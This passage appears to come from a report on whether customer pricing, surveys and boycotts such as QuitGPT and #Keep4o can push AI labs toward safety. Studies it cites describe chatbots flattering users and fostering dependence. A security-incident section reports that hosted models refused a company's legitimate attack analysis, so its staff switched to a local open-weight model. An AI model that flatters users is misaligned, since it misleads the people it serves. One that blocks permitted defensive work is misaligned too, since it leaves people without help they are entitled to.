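(21 / 20)^−4.6 ≈ 0.80

The lab loses about 201,000 subscribers, a fifth of the total, and its monthly revenue falls from $20 million to $16.8 million. If each subscriber costs $5 a month to serve, the revenue left after that cost falls from $15 million to $12.8 million. The extra dollar brings in $0.8 million from the subscribers who stay, but the lab loses the $3 million it was earning from those who left, so it has less money for testing than before it raised the price.

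If every lab raises its price by a dollar, customers can't avoid the increase by switching, so a lab loses only those who stop paying for AI, for example by moving to a free version. The elasticity for a joint rise must be closer to zero than −4.6, but how much closer is uncertain. The table uses −1. Since heavy users can cost much more than $5 a month to serve, it also shows the result for a serving cost of $15.

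| Monthly result for a lab with one million subscribers | Subscribers | Revenue | Left if each costs $5 to serve | Left if each costs $15 to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab charges $20 | 1,000,000 | $20.0 million | $15.0 million | $5.0 million |
| This lab alone charges $21 | 799,000 | $16.8 million | $12.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Every lab charges $21 | 952,000 | $20.0 million | $15.2 million | $5.7 million |

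With a joint price rise, the lab loses about 48,000 subscribers instead of the 201,000 it would lose by acting alone, and it has some extra money for testing. If the elasticity for a joint rise were −2, the lab would lose 9% of its subscribers. That is still less than half of what it would lose by acting alone, but at a serving cost of $5 the lab would be slightly worse off than before the rise.

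In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of US adults how much money they would want in exchange for giving up all chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was $11.40, so a fairly small group values chatbots very highly. If most subscribers belong to that group, few would cancel over a one-dollar price increase. But free versions limit how much the labs can charge, even if they all raise prices together, because a subscriber who stops paying can still use a chatbot.

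Labs that agreed to raise their prices together would probably break competition law. A government could have much the same effect by requiring them all to run the tests, since they would then all face the cost at once. Large customers could also help by asking every lab they deal with for the same safety assurance.

Competition has been pushing down the prices of basic plans. In February 2026 the economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), observed that the standard subscription had stayed at $20 for three years while the models improved greatly, and he credited the ease of switching. That June Google cut its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99, and OpenAI was considering cuts of its own, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). By September Amazon, Microsoft and Figma were reportedly discounting AI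 products too, as PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Mark Down AI Products to Compete With OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes.

Some heavy users have nevertheless had to pay more. According to 极客公园, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 in June that subscribers could use the model within their plans for only two weeks. They would then have to pay by usage, at twice the rate for Anthropic's previous best model. A lab could recover safety costs in this less visible way, but customers who watch their bills could still leave.

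### Why easy switching cuts both ways

The price sensitivity that loses the lab customers in this example also makes a boycott easier. The 201,000 people who would leave over one dollar must think their next-best option is almost as good, because switching would lose each of them less than a dollar a month in value. If they cared even slightly about how the lab tested its models, they could leave over that too, and the lab would have good reason to believe their threat to do so.

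But few customers will demand more testing if they do not know or care about it, while everyone sees the price. At a price of $21 and a serving cost of $5 per subscriber, the lab would need about 139,000 new subscribers who liked its safety policy enough to pay the extra dollar, roughly two for every three it lost, to earn as much as before. It would need still more to pay for the tests.

The lab could instead keep its price at $20 and pay for the tests out of its profits. Spread over a year, a $10 million test would cost 83 cents per subscriber per month at a lab with one million subscribers, but less than two cents at a lab with 50 million. A large lab can therefore afford some extra testing on its own without risking customers over the price. Delaying a new model is riskier, because subscribers are most likely to switch when a competitor releases a new model, and one may do so in the meantime.

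## What kind of safety will customers pay for?

A lab that raises its price to pay for safety tests will lose fewer customers if some of them value the tests. Researchers have estimated what chatbot users would pay for privacy and for answers without advertising. There seems to be no good estimate of what users would pay for tests that protect the public from severe harm.

### What users say they would pay for privacy

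*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, which helps brands track how they appear in chatbots' answers.

The survey included a choice experiment, which estimates how much people value a feature from their choices between products instead of asking them to name a price. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and chose one or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether human reviewers read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

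Zou's model gives each plan a score for how attractive it is:

U = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Training + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price + ε

Review, Training and Ads each equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if not. Price is in dollars, and ε stands for everything else that affects the choice. A computer finds the β values that best fit the choices people made. Dividing β₁ by β₄ gives the price cut that would make up for human review.

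Zou found that removing human review raised the chance that people would choose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar lowered it by about one point. A plan without human review could therefore cost $11.20 more a month and be just as popular. By the same method, avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Avoiding human review was worth more for highly sensitive tasks ($15.24) than for tasks that were not sensitive ($9.45).

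These dollar values are probably too high, because nobody had to pay. Adding a dollar to a plan's price lowered its share of choices by about one percentage point, for example from 50% to 49%, which is a loss of one buyer in fifty. The card payments that Egan and colleagues studied suggest that if one lab alone raised its price from $20 to $21, it would lose about one subscriber in five. If Zou's respondents had been that sensitive to price and had cared just as much about human review, they would have paid about $1 a month to avoid it. The comparison is rough, partly because Zou left out the choices in which people rejected both plans.

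People's behavior also suggests caution. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on what they typed. Those who knew used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing made more difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Similarly, *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of people in the US and UK by the security company F-Secure, found that 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week.

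*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment with real money. In it, 610 people used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalization. They could then bid for a label that would show, without error, whether future AI systems had data security problems. On average, they bid slightly more than the theoretically best amount. People will apparently pay for reliable information about a risk to themselves. But no label can yet show without error whether a model is safe from severe misuse, and such a label would mostly benefit people other than the buyer.

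### Which labs users trust

Zou also asked people to rank AI services by trust, and Claude did best. It was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini, though it had a third of coding tasks.

| Comparison | People who ranked both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 592 | 59% ranked Claude higher |
| Claude and Gemini | 535 | 66% ranked Claude higher |
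| ChatGPT and Gemini | 1,081 | 60% ranked ChatGPT higher |

Only 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it put it among their three most trusted services, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes from this 35-point gap, the largest for any service, that Claude earns trust through use. But 54% of non-users put ChatGPT in their top three, and its gap was 24 points, so about 78% of its users must have done the same. Since Claude's users trust it no more than ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT, Claude's gap is larger because fewer non-users trust it.

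Respondents answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether using Claude makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to start using it. Someone who started using Claude after a bad experience with ChatGPT would naturally rank Claude higher. The ranking questions also did not cover safety tests, and a user may trust a company because its chatbot gives good answers.

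If a reputation for care does attract customers, a small lab has trouble benefiting from it, because most people who might value its caution have never tried its product.

### Giving up AI and changing provider

A person who objects to how one lab behaves can stop using chatbots or switch to another lab's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that users would need to be paid an average of $124.50, with a median of $11.40, to stop using all chatbots for a month. They offered each user a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 and estimated these amounts from the share who accepted each sum. About 12% of users refused even $500. The offers were hypothetical, like Zou's plans.

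Users lose much less by switching providers than by giving up AI altogether. Suppose a user would want $124.50 a month to give up ChatGPT with nothing to replace it, but can get $120 worth of value from Claude at the same price. Switching would leave that user $4.50 a month worse off, plus the trouble of moving. The study found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than those who used one, which the economists take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes.

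A boycott that asks people to give up AI altogether will therefore lose most of the heavy users, who are also the most likely to pay. If it asks them to switch to another lab instead, even a mild preference for a safer company might be enough to persuade them.

Another reason to doubt that people would really pay $11.20 to avoid human review is that half of users would apparently give up every chatbot for a month in return for about the same sum. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the two results even harder to reconcile.

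### The missing price for protection from severe harm

A choice experiment could include the kind of safety that matters most to the public. One plan might come from a lab that lets an outside group test, before release, whether its models can help with biological weapons, and another from a lab that does not. Published experiments have mostly tested other features. Economists who registered a study of chatbot plans with the AEA RCT Registry in 2026 planned to vary price, usage limits, accuracy, data storage and privacy, the type of task, and image generation limits. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) covers a chatbot's purpose, price, privacy and personalization.

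Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medicine, finance and education that differed on eleven ethical principles. One principle, "non-maleficence", covers safety and the prevention of harm. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular principles overall, while sustainability and solidarity were relatively unpopular. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues describe this group as ethically disengaged and content to leave the matter to regulators.

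People respond more strongly to safety when they are choosing a policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people in several countries chose between proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Making safety a proposal's objective raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. The effect ranged from about one point in one country to 22 in another. Respondents were slightly less likely to choose proposals that gave technology firms the job of regulating AI.

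Someone could consistently vote for safety rules and refuse to pay extra for a safer chatbot, because a rule binds every lab while one subscription changes almost nothing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, shows how much people might rationally pay if their money did remove the danger. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth

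$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000

to each person. This is a calculation from the value of a life and does not measure what anyone would spend on AI. A single subscriber cannot buy that protection, so anyone who pays extra for it is acting largely for other people's benefit, and existing experiments give little idea of how many people would do so.

### What businesses look for in a model

Businesses have more money at stake and often have staff who can judge a supplier, but most surveys of why they choose one come from companies with something to sell. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed organizations on why they moved to a new model (quoted in Willison, 2024). "Security and safety considerations" came first at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%).

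Menlo had an interest in that result, since Anthropic promotes itself as a careful lab. The four reasons were chosen almost equally often, and the first combines security with safety. The 46% would include both a bank that switched to stop its files from leaking and one that switched because it worried about biological weapons, and the first kind is surely much more common. The survey is also two years old.

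Reducing costs was the main reason for changing provider in a more recent survey by Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI models. Of the 600 chief information officers surveyed, 55% said they had changed provider at least once, and 81% expected to rely on two or more in 2026. Dataiku benefits if companies believe they need help with several models, but it has less reason to exaggerate the role of price.

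The investment firm a16z, which also backs AI companies, asked technology chiefs at large companies about open models. According to The Decoder, more than a third preferred proprietary models, citing data security, faster improvement and a shortage of AI staff in their own companies. Their trust in labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had grown over two years.

Together, the surveys suggest that businesses will pay to protect their own data, and that labs risk losing customers if they handle data badly. They do not show that any business has chosen a lab because it tests for catastrophic misuse. Researchers could find out whether any have by listing data security, reliability and protection of the public as separate answers in a survey.

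### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some customers have fought for a product that its maker considered less safe. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users liked its warm, encouraging manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. On August 7 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model without warning.

The #Keep4o protests followed, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between August 6 and 14. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work or other tasks. Users who complained about losing their choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to write about rights, consent or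 fair treatment. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

The dispute continued after OpenAI restored the model. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so about two weeks later, on February 13.

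Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign to March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from only 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for keeping or restoring GPT-4o, and 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including safety measures and the switching of sensitive conversations. Few users talked about leaving, with only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify being mainly about alternatives. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its sorting against a human's, so these shares are approximate.

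The campaign delayed the model's retirement by six months and, the second time, won some notice. Its central demand was specific and easy to check, and OpenAI could meet it by running a model it already had. A campaign for safety tests could have the same advantages. But OpenAI went ahead with the final retirement even though posting peaked around that time.

OpenAI had safety reasons for wanting to move people off GPT-4o. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Experiments suggest that customers reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers without flattery, and trusted the model behind them more.

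In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled chatbots: one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week study, people who used a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of a neutral one were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others.

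More flattery does not always please people more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two flattering ones. Average satisfaction was highest for the ordinary chatbot, at 4.41, and was 3.76 for the objective one. A lab might lose customers by removing all of its model's warmth, but it would not necessarily gain any by adding more.

Warning people that a chatbot is flattering them may not protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings made them see it as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them, and they felt just as well understood.

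People still disagree about how much harm flattery does. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that this depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A lonely person might otherwise have talked to a wise friend, or to nobody. Even so, a lab that watches only its ratings and cancellations will tend to make its models more agreeable than is good for users.

### When safeguards drive a customer away

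Safeguards can also stop customers from doing legitimate and urgent work. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models through APIs, which meant sending the models many real attack commands. The labs' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

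The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

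Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint to the labs. But it also advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Companies that follow this advice will have an alternative to the labs that they can use without any lab's permission for some of their most sensitive work.

A refusal delays the customer's work, while the people the same safeguard protects from attack will probably never know it protected them. The lab therefore hears far more from customers who want the safeguard loosened. It could keep these customers without loosening the safeguard for everyone by verifying security teams' identities in advance and letting them submit material it blocks for others. That would take staff time, and an attacker who stole an approved team's account would get the same access.

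## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT achieve?

In early 2026 a group of American activists began asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and switch to another chatbot. Their campaign, QuitGPT, started as a protest against the politics of OpenAI's leaders. It grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon.

### How QuitGPT began

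The organizers described the campaign in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. They were also angry that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen job applicants' résumés. Their first Instagram post on the subject got 20 million views.

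In February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and a "Big Tech SuperPAC", a fund that campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI. After the Pentagon deal, the organizers also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would stop only when someone had verified that OpenAI had met these demands.

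These demands are specific, and outsiders can check some of them because American political funds have to disclose their donors. But few of the demands concern the safety of the models. The website listed complaints about advertising, the environmental impact of data centers, and chatbots that flatter users and make them dependent, but OpenAI could have met every condition for ending the boycott without changing how it tests a model. The demand about the fund is the most closely related to public safety, since laws on AI could require precautions that customers have little reason to pay for.

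The historian Rutger Bregman supplied the campaign's theory. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he argued that the most effective boycotts have one target and require only a small sacrifice because good alternatives exist. He thinks campaigns against Facebook failed because leaving meant losing photos, friends and community groups, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can cancel in ten seconds and find an equally good chatbot.

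The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, one of Bregman's own examples, fits only half of this theory. It had a single target, but taking part was not easy, since Black residents walked or shared cars for 381 days. The boycott ended after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses, so the bus company's losses were not the only cause of its success.

Other campaigns asked for more. Resist and Unsubscribe, started by the business commentator Scott Galloway, listed services from Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and many other companies for people to give up, and recommended QuitGPT to anyone who wanted to do only one thing. In September the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of all generative AI. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, argued that the leading labs were doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. A boycott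 of every lab would suit that complaint better than switching from one lab to another, but it would require people to give up much more.

### What the app data measured

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday, February 27, hours after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on explicit limits on military use. The deal was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread across Reddit and X that weekend.

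The best-known figures on what users did come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported these changes in the United States, each compared with the day before:

| US mobile app measure | Friday, Feb. 27 | Saturday, Feb. 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |
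| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The 295% figure is the increase in ChatGPT uninstalls from Friday to Saturday. It would be the same whether uninstalls rose from 100 to 395 or from 10,000 to 39,500, so it doesn't show what share of users left.

Lee said the app's uninstalls usually change by 9% a day. This must be an average of rises and falls, because uninstalls that grew by 9% every day would reach 13 times their starting level in a month. Uninstalls from Saturday to Tuesday averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, which is a more useful figure. It means that ChatGPT had as many extra uninstalls in those four days as it would normally have in eight. QuitGPT's organizers reported a rise of almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's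 figure for the Saturday, without giving a source.

ChatGPT's downloads fell only slightly. They had risen on the Friday, so Sunday's were only about 6% lower than Thursday's. Much of the drop in daily users was probably the usual weekend dip, when fewer people are at work. Lee found that US daily users were only 2% down on the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. Claude could easily have grown a lot while ChatGPT lost only a small share of its users, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's worldwide audience at 250.5 million mobile users a day after the backlash.

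### How many people cancelled

Uninstalls are a poor guide to lost revenue. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and a subscriber who deletes the app keeps paying until they cancel. Another subscriber might cancel but keep using the free version.

QuitGPT's own totals are an even poorer measure of cancellations. In February it claimed 700,000 people. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* described them as users who had committed to the boycott, but also reported the organizers saying that only tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions. Futurism called the 700,000 "supporters" and noted that people could take part just by spreading the word.

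The total rose to 1.5 million around the time of the Pentagon deal and to 2.5 million within days. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explained that the larger number covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. By June the campaign claimed four million. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the campaign got this number by combining website signatures, social media share counts and data on app use. This method could easily count the same person more than once.

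People have sometimes misreported these numbers as cancellations. The introduction to the Psst.org interview says QuitGPT got more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions, which would be about 8% of ChatGPT's paying users. In the interview, the organizers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify that estimate, and no independent count seems to be public.

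### What 700,000 cancellations would have cost

Suppose that all 700,000 people QuitGPT claimed in February had been paying $20 a month and cancelled for a year. They would have made up 1.4% of OpenAI's 50 million subscribers, and OpenAI would have lost $168 million in revenue. At the 75% margin used earlier for Anthropic, $126 million of that would have been profit. Even an 8% chance of losing that much profit would justify a $10 million safety test.

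The same number of cancellations would have cost OpenAI slightly less profit than the Pentagon contract might bring in. At the same margin, a $200 million contract would earn OpenAI $150 million in profit, as much as it earns in a year from about 833,000 subscribers. The organizers estimated 200,000 cancellations, which would reduce revenue by $48 million a year and profit by $36 million, about a quarter of the potential profit from the contract. The true loss would be smaller, because some of those subscribers would have cancelled anyway.

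The organizers also said that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The figure is about 31 times the yearly revenue from 200,000 subscriptions. The organizers probably multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio of market value to yearly revenue, which assumes that the subscribers would never return.

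In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto judged the boycott too small to threaten OpenAI, based on a laboratory experiment in which small groups abandoned an established convention once a quarter of their members pushed for a new one. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people. Alberto conceded that the experiment was about social norms, not products that people can easily replace. A boycott can also change a company's decision without destroying the company.

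According to the organizers, an offshoot of the campaign at the University of Edinburgh began with one supporter, who collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing about 4,200 individual subscribers.

### Did the boycott cut ChatGPT's market share?

Bregman wrote in March that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, and offered this as a sign that OpenAI was vulnerable. The boycott started too late to explain the fall. Alberto traces the figures to ChatGPT's share of the US mobile app market, which was 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% in January 2026. QuitGPT began only in January 2026, and the Pentagon deal came later.

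Over the same year, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. Their combined gain of about 24 points almost exactly matches ChatGPT's loss. Grok, the one chatbot QuitGPT strongly advised people not to use, gained the most. People were evidently willing to leave ChatGPT or use another chatbot alongside it, but most who did so that year can't have been following QuitGPT's advice.

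A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer users, either. If the market doubles while a company's share drops from 69% to 45%, its number of users still grows by 30%.

### Why Claude gained

Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, February 28. By Lee's figures, it ranked 124th on January 28 and was still outside the top 20 six days before it took the lead. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported instead that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, and that it stayed in the top ten afterward. In both accounts, Claude had passed most of the apps ranked above it before OpenAI signed anything with the Pentagon.

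The advertisements, which made fun of OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, probably helped. Anthropic had also released its Claude 4.6 models that month, and a feature for importing stored information from another chatbot. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* noted that Claude was already doing very well with businesses after several product launches. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported the data firm Similarweb's estimate that Claude's weekly US downloads were about 20 times their January level, and its caution that the defense dispute might not be the only reason.

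The dispute itself gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. Trump attacked the company by name and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. People who had never heard of Claude now had a reason to look it up, whatever they thought of ChatGPT. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday, but OpenAI didn't announce its deal until that night, so protest against the deal can explain little of that rise.

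If people had only wanted to leave ChatGPT, many would presumably have chosen Gemini, which was better known than Claude and whose maker, Google, had no part in the quarrel. Lee found that Gemini's US downloads grew by 9% that weekend, compared with a usual 2%, but this was far less than Claude's growth. Most people who downloaded Claude were therefore probably rewarding Anthropic or curious about it, which makes the episode as much a buycott as a boycott.

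The deal and the anger about it are by far the most likely cause of the jump in ChatGPT uninstalls. A good advertisement for Claude or a new model might lead people to try Claude, but it would not make four times as many people delete ChatGPT on one Saturday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also rose by 775% that day. Claude's growth over the whole of early 2026 had several causes, and nobody has separated their effects.

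### What lasted

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the height of the boycott. At the end of September, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion users in all. The second figure may cover more products than the first, but growth anywhere near 300 million would far exceed the 4.5 million supporters that QuitGPT eventually claimed. OpenAI might have grown slightly faster without the campaign, but such a small difference would not be visible in these totals.

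Subscriptions are harder to track. Alberto put them at roughly 50 million in early March, and the June figure was also about 50 million. Both figures are so rounded that ChatGPT could have gained or lost a million subscribers without the change showing. OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn, but the boycott probably wasn't the cause, since it peaked in March.

Anthropic kept more of its gains. Its paid subscriptions had already more than doubled in 2026 by early March, according to Alberto, and its share of buyers in Egan and colleagues' card data tripled between January and April. OpenAI still had nearly five times as many paying consumers.

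Researchers have measured the effects of two earlier boycotts much more directly, using records of what households bought. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a buycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase vanished within three weeks. The gains were largest in strongly Republican counties, and the study detected no matching fall in strongly Democratic ones.

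In April 2023, conservatives began to boycott Bud Light after the beer brand ran a promotion with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. In *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), the same three researchers found a very different result, with sales over the next three months about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years.

Close substitutes help to explain the difference. A Bud Light drinker could buy Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same shelf at about the same price. Goya's regular customers may have had fewer good substitutes for some of its products, while people who bought Goya to support Trump had little reason to keep stocking up. Bud Light also had many conservative customers to lose, and drinkers often choose a beer in front of their friends.

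Like Bud Light, ChatGPT has close substitutes, which supports Bregman's theory. But a loss on Bud Light's scale would have meant 14 million cancelled subscriptions, 70 times the organizers' estimate. About that many cancellations, lasting a full year, would cost OpenAI as much as delaying a new model by three months. Unlike beer, chatbots keep improving, so boycotters may return for a new model, and they will probably be alone when they decide.

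The QuitGPT campaign continued after news coverage faded. Students organized QuitGPT clubs in Minnesota high schools and a protest rave at the University of California, Berkeley. In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, the campaign issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, which pursues short-term gains and ignores later consequences.

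### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI changed its agreement with the Pentagon three days after announcing it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the original and the clauses added on March 2. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| Subject | Published extract, February 28 | After March 2 |
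|---|---|---|
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Purchased data, such as phone locations | Not mentioned | Included in a ban on deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not mentioned | OpenAI says they would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Models may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

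The line on purchased data matters most. Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, and AI could combine millions of these records to follow individuals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the earlier wording covered only "private information", which would have left data from brokers available. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, had told critics that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). By Monday OpenAI had obtained a clause on such purchases.

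The new terms still have gaps. They forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the military might argue that it can still keep and search information about Americans that it gathered while watching foreigners. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the change significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken the published ones. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

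Customers who wanted a safety assurance therefore got one they cannot fully check. OpenAI can check more, since it runs the models on its own cloud systems with software that looks for forbidden uses. It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

### Who made OpenAI change it?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, to rework the contract after what Axios called "widespread backlash", which included customers. At a staff meeting on March 3, Altman spoke of "extremely difficult brand consequences", according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman defends Pentagon deal internally, calls backlash 'really painful'* (2026). He was presumably thinking about the public as well as the staff when he mentioned the brand. CNN reported that at the same meeting he called rushing the deal out a "mistake".

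OpenAI's employees were pressuring Altman at the same time. Before the deal, many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly described the contract's safeguards as "window dressing", and another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the deal had not been worth it. Altman announced the new clauses in a message to staff before posting it on X, which suggests that employees were the people he most needed to persuade. Some employees, though, told CNN's source that they resented seeing Anthropic treated as a hero after its own years of military work.

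Lawyers and other outside critics had the clearest influence on the amendment's terms. They had spent the weekend asking about phone-location records and the intelligence agencies, and the new terms dealt with both. The boycotters' main message was to cancel ChatGPT, and few ordinary subscribers would have known to ask for specific wording such as "commercially acquired".

The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* favored another explanation, based on leaks that weekend. They revealed that Altman had approached the Pentagon a day after it gave Anthropic an ultimatum, while Anthropic was still negotiating. OpenAI had presented the deal as an attempt to calm the dispute, so the leaks made the company look as though it had taken advantage of a rival. A stronger contract was one way to repair the damage.

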